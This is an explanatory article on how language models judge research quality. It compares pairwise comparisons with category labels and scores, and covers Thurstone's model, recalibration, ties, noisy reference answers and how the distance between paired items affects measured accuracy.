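# Pairwise comparison and category labels for AI evaluators of research quality

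## What a comparison and a category label each ask of an AI evaluator

An AI evaluator of research quality is a language model that judges papers, research proposals or short descriptions of ideas. Whoever runs it can ask it to assign one piece of research to a quality category or to pick the stronger of two pieces. The two tasks require partly different abilities, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

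Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, print two research pitches that show the difference. A language model condensed each pitch from a published management article into a paragraph. The first describes an experiment that compares job applicants who list video gaming on their résumés with applicants who list volleyball. Its stated contribution is some initial evidence on how recruiters view gaming skills. The second is about people who work hard for the sake of their families. The hypothesis is that the extra effort drains them and leads to conflict at home, and a survey of employees and their partners would test it.

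If the evaluator labels the pitches first, it sees the gaming pitch with a page of instructions that define novelty and usefulness and describe four classes. "Exceptional" work is strong on both counts and suits the most prestigious journals, "strong" work is clearly good on one and reasonable on the other, "fair" work is incremental, and "limited" work lacks both qualities. The evaluator must answer with only one of those words. It then does the same for the family pitch, and could easily answer "fair" both times. To choose a label, it needs an opinion of each pitch and must also know how little novelty still counts as "modest", which depends on where management scholars set that threshold.

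Now the evaluator sees the two pitches side by side, with no classes or criteria, and picks the stronger. It might choose the family pitch because it identifies a downside of something researchers usually treat as a benefit. It can choose without deciding where "fair" ends and "limited" begins. Whether the choice is correct depends on an outside standard, such as journal rank. If both articles appeared in journals of equal rank, there is no correct answer by that standard, so Gong and colleagues pair only pitches from different ranks.

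### Three formats and their scoring rules

An item is anything the evaluator judges, and the reference answer is the outcome that determines whether the evaluator was right. The evaluator assigns a category label by placing one item in one of a few quality classes. It also gives numerical scores to one item at a time, but on a finer scale. In a comparison, it sees two items together and must choose between them.

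| Format | Evaluator sees | Example of output | Scoring rule | Result of guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category label | One item, class definitions | "Fair" | Label must equal the reference label | 25% with four equally common classes |
| Numerical score | One item, a scale | 7 | Closeness to the reference score, agreement in rank order, or same side of a cutoff | Depends on the rule |
| Comparison | Two items | "paper_2" | Chosen item must stand higher on the reference scale | 50% |

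Labels are usually scored by exact match, so an evaluator that calls an exceptional item "strong" gets no more credit than one that calls it "limited".

There is no single natural rule for checking numerical scores against human judgments. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) had language models rate conference papers from 1 to 10 and compared the ratings with those of human reviewers in several ways. One was rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists put the papers in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Another was whether the model and the reviewers placed a paper on the same side of 6, the study's acceptance threshold.

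Comparisons are the simplest to score. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026) has the model return a short structured answer with one field, "paper_1" or "paper_2", and the software ignores anything else the model writes.

A choice between two items can also come from separate judgements. If the evaluator gives one proposal a 4 and another a 2, it implicitly prefers the first, though it never saw the two together. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark of AI safety research proposals, tests models both by direct comparison and by separate scoring.

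The pair distance is the gap between two items on the reference scale. With four tiers, an exceptional item and a strong one are at distance 1 and form an adjacent pair, while an exceptional item and a limited one are at distance 3. On a numerical scale, the distance is the difference in points.

### What guessing earns

If four quality tiers are equally common, an evaluator that picks labels at random is right a quarter of the time. An evaluator that labels every paper "strong" is right just as often, even though its answers don't distinguish one paper from another. In a pairwise comparison, random guessing is right half the time.

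The 25% baseline holds only for balanced categories. When one category is larger than the rest, an evaluator that always names it will be right as often as that category occurs. Huang and Zhou studied 11,513 submissions to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, and 59.5% of them fell below the acceptance line, so a program that rejects every paper would be 59.5% accurate. Comparisons avoid this problem because a random choice between two items is right 50% of the time whatever the mix of tiers, provided one of the two is always the right answer.

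An accuracy of 40% on four labels and one of 60% on comparisons therefore cannot go side by side as they stand. A common adjustment, which Gong and colleagues use for their labels, is to ask how much of the room above chance the evaluator has covered:

(accuracy − chance) / (100% − chance)

The adjusted accuracy is (40 − 25) / 75, or 20%, for the labels and (60 − 50) / 50, also 20%, for the comparisons. The adjustment accounts for the accuracy expected from guessing, but it does not make the two scores directly comparable. An error of one tier makes a label wrong but may not change the result of a comparison. Comparison accuracy also depends on which pairs the experimenter chose. Replacing pairs from adjacent tiers with pairs from distant tiers would probably raise the 60%, even with the same evaluator.

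### Ordering and placement

Ordering is how well an evaluator ranks items, regardless of the particular scores or labels it gives them. Placement is where those scores or labels fall relative to the boundaries between categories.

An invented example with five papers shows how a comparison differs from a category label. A score of 8 or above means exceptional, 6 up to 8 strong, 4 up to 6 fair, and below 4 limited.

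| Paper | Reference score | Reference label | Evaluator's score | Evaluator's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.5 | Exceptional | 8.8 | Exceptional |
| B | 7.0 | Strong | 8.2 | Exceptional |
| C | 5.5 | Fair | 7.6 | Strong |
| D | 4.5 | Fair | 7.1 | Strong |
| E | 3.0 | Limited | 6.4 | Strong |

The evaluator ranks all five papers correctly, so its scores imply the right preference in all ten pairs. But only one of its five labels is correct, which is worse than if it had called every paper "fair". The labels are wrong because its scores are 1.9 points too high on average and bunched near the top. Moving the category boundaries up to 7, 8 and 8.5 makes all five labels correct without changing the order of the papers.

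Huang and Zhou asked GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, to rate 232 papers from their abstracts. Its ratings averaged 2.1 points above the human ones, and 97% of them lay between 6 and 8. Their rank correlation with the reviewers' scores was 0.42, so they did contain information about the order of the papers. But the model rated only 4.3% of the papers that reviewers had scored below 6 low enough to reject.

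A sentence in the prompt can also change which label a model assigns. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) had twelve models sort 1,099 machine learning proposals into high and low soundness, meaning whether the planned experiments could properly test the hypothesis. With a standard prompt, the models approved 74.0% of the low-soundness proposals and recognised 91.8% of the high-soundness ones. When told to answer "low" unless a proposal was clearly strong, they approved only 19.9% of the low-soundness proposals but recognised just 36.2% of the high-soundness ones. Averaging the success rates for the two groups gives 58.9% with the standard prompt and about 58% with the strict one, so on average the models were no better at telling the groups apart. But Claude Opus 4.6 improved under the strict prompt, while GPT-5.4 rejected everything.

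People also have trouble assigning category labels. Gong and colleagues asked 48 editors and editorial board members to label management pitches. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement on the exact label, was 0.047, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is full agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, which in its ordinal form treats a disagreement of one tier as milder than one of three, was 0.307. Gong and colleagues conclude that the experts share a rough sense of which pitches are better but draw the boundaries between categories in different places. That seems a fair reading, though alpha does not measure ordering alone, because a rater who orders the pitches as the others do but labels them more harshly will also lower it.

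A comparison removes the need for placement, and for the same reason it cannot supply any. To turn many comparisons into a ranking, *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every paper a strength. If two papers have strengths s and t, the first beats the second with probability

1 / (1 + e^(t − s))

Only the difference between s and t appears in the formula. Adding 5 to every paper's strength changes no prediction, so comparisons cannot determine where the scale begins. This helps when a new version of a model becomes more generous to all papers alike, because its comparisons need not change even though its scores drift. However, comparing ten poor proposals still produces a winner, and the ranking does not show that the winner is poor. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) describes the same limit in document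 retrieval, where Yan and colleagues (2024) found that a language model ranked documents well from pairwise prompts but that the resulting scores had no absolute meaning.

### Reference answers and their noise

Nobody can look up the true quality of a research idea, so studies of AI evaluators use proxies, each with its own faults.

Journal tier is one source of category labels. Gong and colleagues sort 19 management journals into four tiers, with the *Academy of Management Journal* in the highest and the *Journal of Personnel Psychology* in the lowest, and label each pitch with the tier of the journal that published the article. These labels are easy to collect and reflect real editorial decisions. But the editors judged the whole article, while the evaluator sees only the idea. A modest idea with excellent data can therefore get a higher label than a good idea held back by weak writing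 or an unsympathetic reviewer.

The mean reviewer score comes closer to a direct judgement, but it is noisy. For ICLR 2025, Huang and Zhou estimate that differences between papers account for about 33% of the variation in single reviewers' scores, and disagreement among reviewers accounts for the rest. For the mean of the four or so reviews that a paper typically receives, differences between papers account for 66%. The square root of that share, about 0.81, is the highest correlation with the mean score that even a flawless evaluator could be expected to reach. This ceiling depends on the sample, and it rises to 0.95 for their set of 232 papers, which they picked to cover the whole range of scores.

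To reduce reviewer noise, Ho and colleagues keep only papers whose reviewers largely agreed. They label papers with a mean soundness score of 3 or more as high and those with 2 or less as low, and drop the rest. This makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes from the test the middling proposals that an evaluator would meet in practice.

Expert preference is the natural standard for proposals that nobody has carried out yet, but experts can disagree a lot. Baig and colleagues estimate that experienced safety researchers agreed on the better of two proposals 53% of the time before discussing them, when chance agreement would be 50%. After discussion, and counting only confident judgements with a clear gap in scores, the estimate was 77%. A model's score against one expert can be higher than the rate at which experts agree with each other. For example, if two experts err independently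 and each is right 87% of the time, they agree on about 77% of pairs (0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 0.77), but a perfect evaluator would match either of them 87% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because real experts share some blind spots.

An advantage of citations is that they accumulate without anyone running a study. *TastyBench*, an early-stage research post, ranks 38 reinforcement learning papers by citations per month over their first 15 months. The post describes this measure as a probably flawed proxy for research taste. Citations arrive late, and a paper in a famous venue collects more of them regardless of its merits.

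### Who needs such evaluators

Conferences have the most immediate use for AI evaluators. The major machine learning conferences now receive more than 10,000 submissions a year, and the supply of reviewers has not kept up. According to Huang and Zhou, ICLR ran a randomised trial of feedback from language models in 2025, and AAAI gave every main-track submission an AI review in 2026. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* proposes sending extra human reviewers to the papers near the acceptance line, and a coarse ordering is enough to find them. A system that recommends rejection for individual papers also has to put each paper in the right category, or it will recommend accepting nearly everything, as GPT-4o-mini does.

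Laboratories that automate research have a similar problem at an earlier stage. AI agents can already propose hypotheses, write the code and run the experiments, so a flawed idea that nobody stops will use up computing time and may produce a convincing but worthless paper. Ho and colleagues built their benchmark around screening ideas at this stage. Baig and colleagues have AI safety research in mind, where many questions have no automatic test of success and a poor choice of direction can waste much work. A laboratory with twenty proposals and the money for two can make much of its choice by comparing them. If it also wants to know whether any of the twenty is worth funding, it needs an evaluator that can assign each proposal to a category.

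## Why comparisons can show a difference that labels hide

An evaluator's impression of a paper may be slightly better on a second reading. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Louis Thurstone worked out how often someone whose impressions vary this way will still pick the better of two items. The same reasoning gives the accuracy of category labels, and it explains how an evaluator can compare papers well but label most of them wrongly.

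### Thurstone's model of a choice

The psychologist Thurstone was thinking of people who grade specimens such as handwriting samples, children's drawings and English compositions. A person who compares the same two specimens again sometimes gives a different answer, so the impression a specimen makes must vary from one occasion to the next. Thurstone defined his scale of quality so that the impressions of each specimen form a normal distribution around their most common value.

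In the simplest version, each item has a quality q. The evaluator perceives x, which is q plus a random error with mean 0 and standard deviation s. When it sees two items, it picks the one with the higher x. Suppose the better item is ahead by a distance d. The perceived difference is d on average, but it contains two errors. If these are independent, their variances add up to 2s², and the standard deviation of the difference is s√2. The evaluator chooses correctly whenever the perceived difference is above zero, which happens with probability

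Φ(d / (s√2))

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The formula gives 50% for two equally good items and approaches 100% as the distance grows relative to the noise.

The Bradley–Terry formula uses a logistic curve instead of the normal one. With the noise written in as a constant c, it becomes

1 / (1 + e^(−d/c))

With c = 0.83 the curve nearly coincides with Thurstone's for s = 1.

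| Distance d | Thurstone, s = 1 | Bradley–Terry, c = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 77% |
| 2 | 92% | 92% |
| 3 | 98% | 97% |

The choice between the two rarely matters in practice. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) point out in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* that the logistic form is popular because it is easy to fit.

Both formulas are simplifications. In Thurstone's model, an item's position on the scale is the impression it typically makes on the evaluator, so calling q the item's true quality assumes that this typical impression is correct. The assumption is false for an evaluator that always overrates papers with fashionable vocabulary, even if its opinions are consistent.

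Using a single value of s also assumes that all items are equally hard to judge. A companion paper, Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* (1927), shows what happens when they are not. If the items were research proposals instead of the handwriting specimens, a clear proposal might beat a weaker one 90% or 95% of the time. A vague proposal as good as the clear one might beat the same weaker proposal only 70% or 80% of the time, because impressions of it vary more. A lower win rate therefore doesn't always mean lower quality.

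### Four tiers, worked through

If limited, fair, strong and exceptional papers are at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on the quality scale, the tiers are equally common, and s = 1, the evaluator gets 76% of comparisons right for adjacent tiers, 92% for tiers two apart and 98% for tiers three apart, as in the table above.

The best boundaries between labels lie halfway between the tiers, at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. A fair paper gets the right label only if its perceived quality falls between 0.5 and 1.5, which happens 38% of the time. The rate is the same for a strong paper. Papers in the top and bottom tiers can be misjudged in one direction without getting the wrong label, so their labels are right 69% of the time. The average across the four tiers is 54%.

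Now let the evaluator become generous and reluctant to use the ends of the scale. Instead of x it reports

2 + 0.3(x − 1.5)

A paper perceived at 0 gets a score of 1.55 and a paper perceived at 3 gets 2.45, both within the "strong" range of 1.5 to 2.5. The evaluator calls about 71% of all papers "strong", and its label accuracy drops to 35%. It labels 86% of the strong papers correctly, but 12% of the fair ones and almost none of the limited ones. Its comparisons are as good as before, because a paper with a higher x still gets a higher score.

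The labels can also hide a difference between two evaluators. Suppose a second evaluator uses the same squeezed scale but has steadier impressions, with s = 0.7.

| | Noise s = 1 | Noise s = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of adjacent tiers | 76% | 84% |
| Labels with ideal boundaries | 54% | 64% |
| Labels from the squeezed scale | 35% | 35% |

A laboratory that tested both evaluators with labels would conclude that they were equally good. The steadier evaluator is better at recognising strong papers, but it also calls even more of the fair ones "strong", and the two effects cancel. A test with comparisons would show a gap of eight percentage points, and a test with labels would show a gap of ten if the boundaries were right.

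The squeezed scale puts the boundaries in the wrong place and produces many ties. When the evaluator judges papers separately, it may also be more lenient with one than with the other, a third problem that this example leaves out. Each of the three problems has its own remedy.

### Recalibration for misplaced boundaries

Anyone who has the evaluator's unrounded scores can correct for their narrow range by moving the boundaries between labels. Changing the boundaries from 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 to 1.7, 2.0 and 2.3 brings label accuracy back to 54% without any comparisons.

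The effect of the correction depends on whether it comes before or after the rounding. If the laboratory kept only the labels, its best option is to read every "fair" as "limited" and leave the other labels unchanged, which raises accuracy from 35% to 43%. Relabelling cannot separate the fair and strong papers to which the evaluator gave the same label.

In practice, nobody knows the formula that distorts the scores, so recalibration needs a sample of items with reference answers. One method, which *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) adapts to language models, maps each percentile of the evaluator's scores to the same percentile of human scores, so the evaluator's median becomes the human median. *Who Drifted* (2026) tried simpler corrections on a small Google model, fitting them to a stronger model's ratings of 600 items and checking them on the next 600. The corrections removed nearly all the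 average bias on every criterion, and most of the improvement came from adding a constant. On verbosity, however, the small model's ratings had almost no relation to the stronger model's. After correction, they provided little information beyond the average rating, because recalibration cannot add distinctions that are missing from the original ratings.

The human ratings must also be stable. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) recommends recalibration only for criteria on which human annotators agree.

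Recalibration of this kind keeps the order of the scores, so it does little for someone who only wants to pick the better of two items. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) applied an order-preserving correction to the scores that five language models gave to chatbot answers. The correlation with the reference scores rose by about 23% on average, but the models got no better at picking the best answer. Their share of the possible gain over a random pick fell by 0.3 percentage points. Recalibration can help more with decisions that depend on a cutoff. Huang and Zhou found that it removed the advantage of comparisons in accepting and rejecting papers.

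### A finer scale for ties

When the evaluator with the squeezed scale and s = 1 labels a fair paper and a strong one separately, the labels put them in the right order 22% of the time, tie them 75% of the time and reverse them 3% of the time. For the other two adjacent pairs, the figures are 39%, 54% and 7%. If a coin toss breaks the ties, the evaluator picks the strong paper over the fair one 60% of the time, versus 76% when it compares them directly.

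Most of the loss comes from crowding nearly everything into one category rather than from having only four. With ideal boundaries between the four categories, the same two papers would tie only 23% of the time, and choosing by label, with a coin toss for ties, would be right 74% of the time. Keeping one decimal place in the squeezed scores would also solve the problem, since only about 7% of these pairs would then tie.

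Human reviewers produce many ties too. *Integrating Rankings into Quantized Scores in Peer Review* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis of NeurIPS 2016, a large machine learning conference where reviewers gave the same score to both papers in over 30% of the pairs they reviewed. Ties were even more common among the top and middling papers. Liu and colleagues propose having reviewers rank the papers they review as well as score them. Their method treats a reported 6 as anything between 5.5 and 6.5 and uses the ranking to decide where in that interval each paper goes. On reviews from ICLR 2017, the method reduced ranking errors by about 30% compared with the best alternative they tested.

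Language models bunch their scores more tightly. In Huang and Zhou's sample, 87 of the 232 papers shared the highest score that GPT-4o-mini gave, so nobody could have used the scores to pick the top twenty. *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark of how well models propose hypotheses, found that 95% to 98% of the scores in its scientific domains were 4 or higher on a scale from 1 to 5. Its head-to-head comparisons spread the competing models over hundreds of rating points. The scores and comparisons agreed on the broad order of the models but differed on the finer order, with rank correlations between 0.52 and 0.82. These rankings are better evidence than the paper's conclusion that scoring compresses the differences at least 430-fold, because that figure divides points on one scale by points on an unrelated one.

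Landesberg tested directly whether tied scores hide a preference. GPT-5 scored chatbot answers from 0 to 100, one at a time, and then compared the same answers in 7,000 pairs. Its separate scores tied on 59.8% of the pairs, but it declared a tie in only 3.9% of the comparisons. In 3,662 pairs, its separate scores tied but the reference scores favoured one answer. When it compared these pairs, GPT-5 chose the better answer 78.5% of the time, so it could often tell apart answers that it had scored equally. Its accuracy also rose with the gap between the answers, from 66.3% for small gaps to 94.1% for large ones, as Thurstone's formula would suggest.

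GPT-5 used only about twenty of the 101 numbers available in that study. A finer scale is therefore not enough to prevent ties if the evaluator mostly uses a few values. When Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) lengthened the scale from 9 points to 99 in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, the share of ties in GPT-4o's scores rose from 17% to 20%.

Averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, did work. Before a language model writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible one. If it gives a 7 a probability of 60% and an 8 a probability of 40%, it will normally write 7, but the weighted average is 7.4. Another paper might also get a 7 with an average of 6.8. Wang and colleagues found that using this average raised GPT-4o's accuracy on RewardBench, a test with known preferences between chatbot answers, from 84% to 88%. When the written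 scores tied, the average was higher for the right answer 72% of the time.

Separate scores can match comparisons when each score is an average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, had five open models rate political texts for qualities such as the negativity of a campaign advertisement. When the prompts included five worked examples, scores averaged in this way ordered the texts at least as well as comparisons did. These were not research papers, but the result seriously challenges the idea that comparisons are better in general. In practice, companies that sell access to closed models often reveal few or none of the probabilities the method needs, and averaging changes little when a model puts nearly all its probability on one number.

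A tie can also be the right answer. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) analysed the scores that GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, gave to 480 chatbot answers, 61% of which received exactly 0.85. In a small set of pairs, the scores tied for 12 of the 14 pairs whose answers came from practically the same system, but for only 2 of the 20 in which one answer came from a system made to be unhelpful. Sood considers hesitation over close pairs to be information worth keeping. An evaluator forced to choose will name a winner even when it detects no difference.

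### Side-by-side reading for shared errors

The formula with s√2 assumes that the two errors are independent. Thurstone's full equation allows them to be correlated. If r is the correlation and both items have the same noise, the variance of the perceived difference is

2s²(1 − r)

Thurstone explained a positive r with the example of a grader who looks at two specimens in "a mood slightly more generous and tolerant than ordinarily". Both seem better than usual by a similar amount, so the choice between them hardly changes. In the four-tier example, raising r from 0 to 0.5 lifts the accuracy for adjacent tiers from 76% to 84%, and an r of 0.8 lifts it to 94%. An r of 0.5 halves the variance of the difference between the two scores, which makes one side-by-side reading as accurate as averaging two separate readings of each paper. Matching an r of 0.8 would take five separate readings of each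 paper.

Comparing two papers cancels only some of an evaluator's errors. If the evaluator scores every paper too high by the same amount, that error cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, whether or not it read the papers together. If the amount changes from one reading to the next, the error cancels only when both papers are in the same reading. If the evaluator overrates one paper because of its jargon, the error remains, and it may be just as large when the papers are side by side.

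Language models' ratings change from one reading to the next. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had models rate the same answers ten times, and even the most consistent models departed from their usual rating about a quarter of the time. When Huang and Zhou ran GPT-4o-mini three times on the whole set of ICLR submissions, the agreement between runs was 0.42 on a scale where 1 means identical ratings. But neither result shows that the variation would affect two papers alike. If each paper's rating varies independently, r is zero and reading the papers side by side cancels none of the variation.

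The correlation can also be negative, because an excellent specimen may make its neighbour look worse than it would alone, which exaggerates the difference between them. Thurstone expected this contrast to be strong for lifted weights and shades of grey but slight for complicated things such as handwriting, where he thought it safe to assume r = 0. If research papers resemble handwriting in this respect, reading them together adds little to what recalibration and a finer scale provide.

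Wang and colleagues' results allow a rough check, because their averaged scores rarely tie. GPT-4o got 88.0% of RewardBench pairs right from separate scores and 90.5% from direct choices. If all pairs had the same distance and s stayed the same, an r of about 0.2 would account for the improvement. The true r is probably lower, because GPT-4o saw each pair in both orders, and averaging two readings reduces noise. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, got 79.3% right from separate scores and at best 74.2% from direct choices. Wang and colleagues suspect that only a capable model can make good use of two texts at once. Showing two items together also introduces new errors, such as a preference for whichever comes first.

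The evaluator benefits from shared errors only if it sees both items in one prompt and compares them directly. Subtracting two scores from separate prompts is not enough, no matter how fine the scale is.

### Do comparisons throw information away?

The scores of two papers imply which one the evaluator prefers and by how much, whereas a comparison gives only the preference. Processing data cannot add information about what the data describe, a result in information theory called the data processing inequality. It seems to follow that scores can never do worse than comparisons.

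The argument contains a hidden assumption, namely that an evaluator asked to compare would give the same answer that its scores imply. Shah and colleagues tested this with people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They set seven tasks and gave each one to 100 workers. In each task, some workers gave a number for every item and the others chose between two items, with the format assigned at random. The researchers then turned the numbers into choices, counting a tie as half an error. A fuller version of the work, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), gives these error rates:

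| Task | Direct comparison | Choice derived from scores |
|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% |

Direct comparison had the lower error in six of the seven tasks, and workers finished it faster in all seven. Taglines and search results had no correct answer, so error in those two tasks means how often workers disagreed. Comparison did slightly worse for taglines, the task closest to judging research ideas. Several of the other gaps are small, but the results are enough to refute the claim that scoring can never do worse than comparison. Shah and colleagues suggest the reason is that people do not compare two things by first giving each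 a score.

A less noisy answer can still contain less information, so the experiments don't settle which format gives better estimates of quality. According to *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, the number of items and the number of answers affect the error in the same way in both formats, so the choice depends on how much noisier a score is than a comparison and how widely the items differ in quality. The paper also combined the answers of five workers at a time in three of the tasks. For city distances, the average squared error was 0.17 with comparisons and 0.33 with scores. For spelling mistakes, where the two formats were almost equally noisy, it was 0.358 with comparisons and 0.350 with scores. Comparisons gave the better ordering in all three tasks.

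Sood replies that the size of a gap is useful only if it is reliable. A difference between 0.81 and 0.86 is meaningful if the evaluator uses its scale the same way for every topic, prompt and model version. If the scale drifts by 0.05 between Monday and Friday, the gap may reflect only the day each paper was scored. Discarding the gap then loses nothing and prevents a false impression of precision.

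But levels don't have to be perfectly stable to be useful. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, consider two reviewers who each score a different paper. Each reviewer gives better papers higher scores but may otherwise use the scale in any way. Rankings provide no information here because neither reviewer has seen both papers. Wang and Shah prove that a rule based on the scores always has a better chance than a coin toss of picking the better paper, provided the papers were assigned to the reviewers at random. The rule picks the paper with the higher score slightly more often than not, and does so more often when the gap between the scores is larger.

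Suppose a lenient reviewer would give the better of two papers 0.9 and the worse one 0.7, while a strict reviewer would give them 0.3 and 0.1. If the lenient reviewer gets the better paper, the scores are 0.9 and 0.1, and the better paper leads by 0.8. If the papers are swapped, the scores are 0.7 and 0.3, and the worse paper leads by 0.4. The gap is always larger when the better paper has the higher score, so a rule that is more likely to pick the higher-scoring paper when the gap is large will be right more than half the time. With one of the weightings that Wang and Shah suggest, the rule finds the better paper 54% of the time in this example, a small gain over guessing that doesn't require calibrating the reviewers' scales.

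Some decisions also depend on how much better one proposal is than another. Sood accepts that comparisons are not enough for weighing costs against benefits, which a laboratory has to do when it decides whether the better of two proposals is worth twice the computing time. The laboratory then needs scores that mean the same thing for every proposal, and it can check whether they do by having the evaluator score a few proposals again on another day.

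## Choosing which pairs to compare and how far apart they should be

Most evaluators do well on distant pairs and make many errors on adjacent ones, so a single accuracy figure means little without the number of pairs of each kind in the test.

### One evaluator on three mixes of pairs

With four tiers of equal size, there are six ways to combine two different tiers. Three combine adjacent tiers, two combine tiers that are two apart, and one combines the top and bottom tiers, which are three apart. Each combination contains the same number of pairs (900 if each tier has 30 items). If the experimenter draws pairs at random and leaves out those from the same tier, half will come from adjacent tiers, a third from tiers two apart and a sixth from tiers three apart.

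Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) used this mix in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, an extended version of their study of management pitches. They drew 300 pairs from 120 pitches and asked each model to pick the stronger pitch without showing it any tiers or criteria. One model was a version of GPT-4.1 that they had fine-tuned on 4,479 other pitches and the tiers of the journals that published them.

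| Evaluator | Distance 1 (150 pairs) | Distance 2 (100 pairs) | Distance 3 (50 pairs) | All 300 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 78.7% | 89% | 92% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.2 High | 69.3% | 85% | 94% | 78.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.7% | 86% | 86% | 77.3% |
| GPT-4.1, original | 69.3% | 79% | 90% | 76.0% |

The fine-tuned model was right on 118 of the 150 adjacent pairs and on 135 of the other 150, or 90%. Its overall score is an average of the three accuracies, weighted by the share of pairs at each distance:

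(1/2 × 78.7) + (1/3 × 89) + (1/6 × 92) = 84.3

Other weights give the accuracy to expect from the same model on another mix.

| Mix (distance 1 / 2 / 3) | GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | GPT-4.1, original | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly adjacent (80% / 15% / 5%) | 80.9% | 71.8% | 9.1 points |
| Random (50% / 33% / 17%) | 84.3% | 76.0% | 8.3 points |
| Mostly distant (10% / 30% / 60%) | 89.8% | 84.6% | 5.1 points |

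The original GPT-4.1 would score 84.6% on the mostly distant mix, slightly more than the fine-tuned version scores on the random mix. Someone comparing those two figures would conclude that fine-tuning had achieved nothing. Distant pairs also shrink the difference between the two models when both are tested on the same mix, because even the weaker model gets most of them right. At distance 3 alone, GPT-5.2 High would come first, with 47 correct answers against 46 for the fine-tuned model.

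### How fast accuracy should rise with distance

If the tiers are evenly spaced, Thurstone's formula predicts an evaluator's accuracy on distant pairs from its accuracy on adjacent ones. The fine-tuned model's 78.7% accuracy on adjacent pairs equals Φ(0.795), so the formula predicts Φ(1.59), or 94.4%, for pairs two tiers apart and Φ(2.385), or 99.1%, for pairs three tiers apart.

| Evaluator | Distance 2, predicted | Distance 2, observed | Distance 3, predicted | Distance 3, observed |
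|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 94.4% | 89% | 99.1% | 92% |
| GPT-5.2 High | 84.4% | 85% | 93.5% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.5% | 86% | 92.8% | 86% |
| GPT-4.1, original | 84.4% | 79% | 93.5% | 90% |

GPT-5.2 High matches the prediction almost exactly, but the fine-tuned model does worse than predicted. It made 11 errors at distance 2 and 4 at distance 3, where the prediction was about six and fewer than one. Chance could explain part of the difference, since there are only 50 pairs at the longest distance and the accuracy on adjacent pairs is uncertain by six or seven points in either direction.

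Uneven spacing between the tiers cannot explain the result at distance 3. Gong and colleagues describe the strong journals as typically just below the elite ones, so the gap between strong and exceptional may well be small. Suppose the model's accuracy was 62% across that gap and 90% and 84% across the other two. The average would still be 78.7%, but the three distances would add up to more than they do with even spacing, and the prediction for distance 3 would rise to 99.5%.

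Huang and Zhou did a similar check with conference papers that reviewers had scored on a numerical scale. They had GPT-4o-mini compare abstracts and turned the results into Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. A paper gains points for each win and loses points for each defeat, and surprising results change its rating more. Each of the 232 papers was in about ten comparisons. Huang and Zhou then checked the ratings against the reviewers' mean scores for every possible pair, the great majority of which the model had never compared directly. The ratings put 64.5% of all pairs in the right order, and more than 75% of the pairs whose mean scores were at least four points apart.

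These figures are close to what Thurstone's curve predicts. The correlation between the ratings and the reviewers' scores was 0.40, and the sample had about 30 papers at each score from 2 to 8 and fewer at the extremes. If errors are normally distributed, these facts imply 64% for all pairs and 76% for pairs at least four points apart.

The sample contains many more distant pairs than a real conference would, because most submissions receive middling scores. Reviewer noise makes up about a third of the variance in mean scores among all submissions, but only about a tenth in the sample. If the amount of noise is the same in both, the mean scores of all submissions have a standard deviation of about 1.15 points, compared with 2.16 in the sample. A typical pair would therefore be closer in score, and the same curve predicts that the ratings would order only 57% of random pairs correctly, even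 though the evaluator would be no worse.

### Noisy reference answers

The reference answer is sometimes wrong about which item is better. Suppose it points the wrong way in a share e of the pairs, and the evaluator's own errors are independent of this. An evaluator that judges correctly with probability p then agrees with the reference with probability

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

If a fraction e of the reference answers is wrong, a flawless evaluator can expect to score only 1 − e. With 8% of the answers wrong, the highest expected score is 92%.

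How e changes with distance depends on the kind of error. Random disagreement among reviewers matters most for close pairs. A rough calculation with normal distributions suggests that, in Huang and Zhou's sample, a flawless evaluator would agree with the reviewers' order on 84% of pairs one point apart, 98% of pairs two points apart and practically all pairs four points apart. Reviewer noise therefore explains almost none of the Elo ratings' errors on pairs at least four points apart. Those errors come from GPT-4o-mini's judgement, the small number of comparisons, or qualities that reviewers saw in the paper but that the abstract does not show.

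The tier of the journal a paper appears in reflects the paper's execution as well as its idea, so an evaluator that sees only the idea can get a pair wrong even when the journals are three tiers apart. Choosing journals further apart does not reduce this kind of error, whereas ambiguity about which tier a journal belongs to mostly affects pairs from adjacent tiers.

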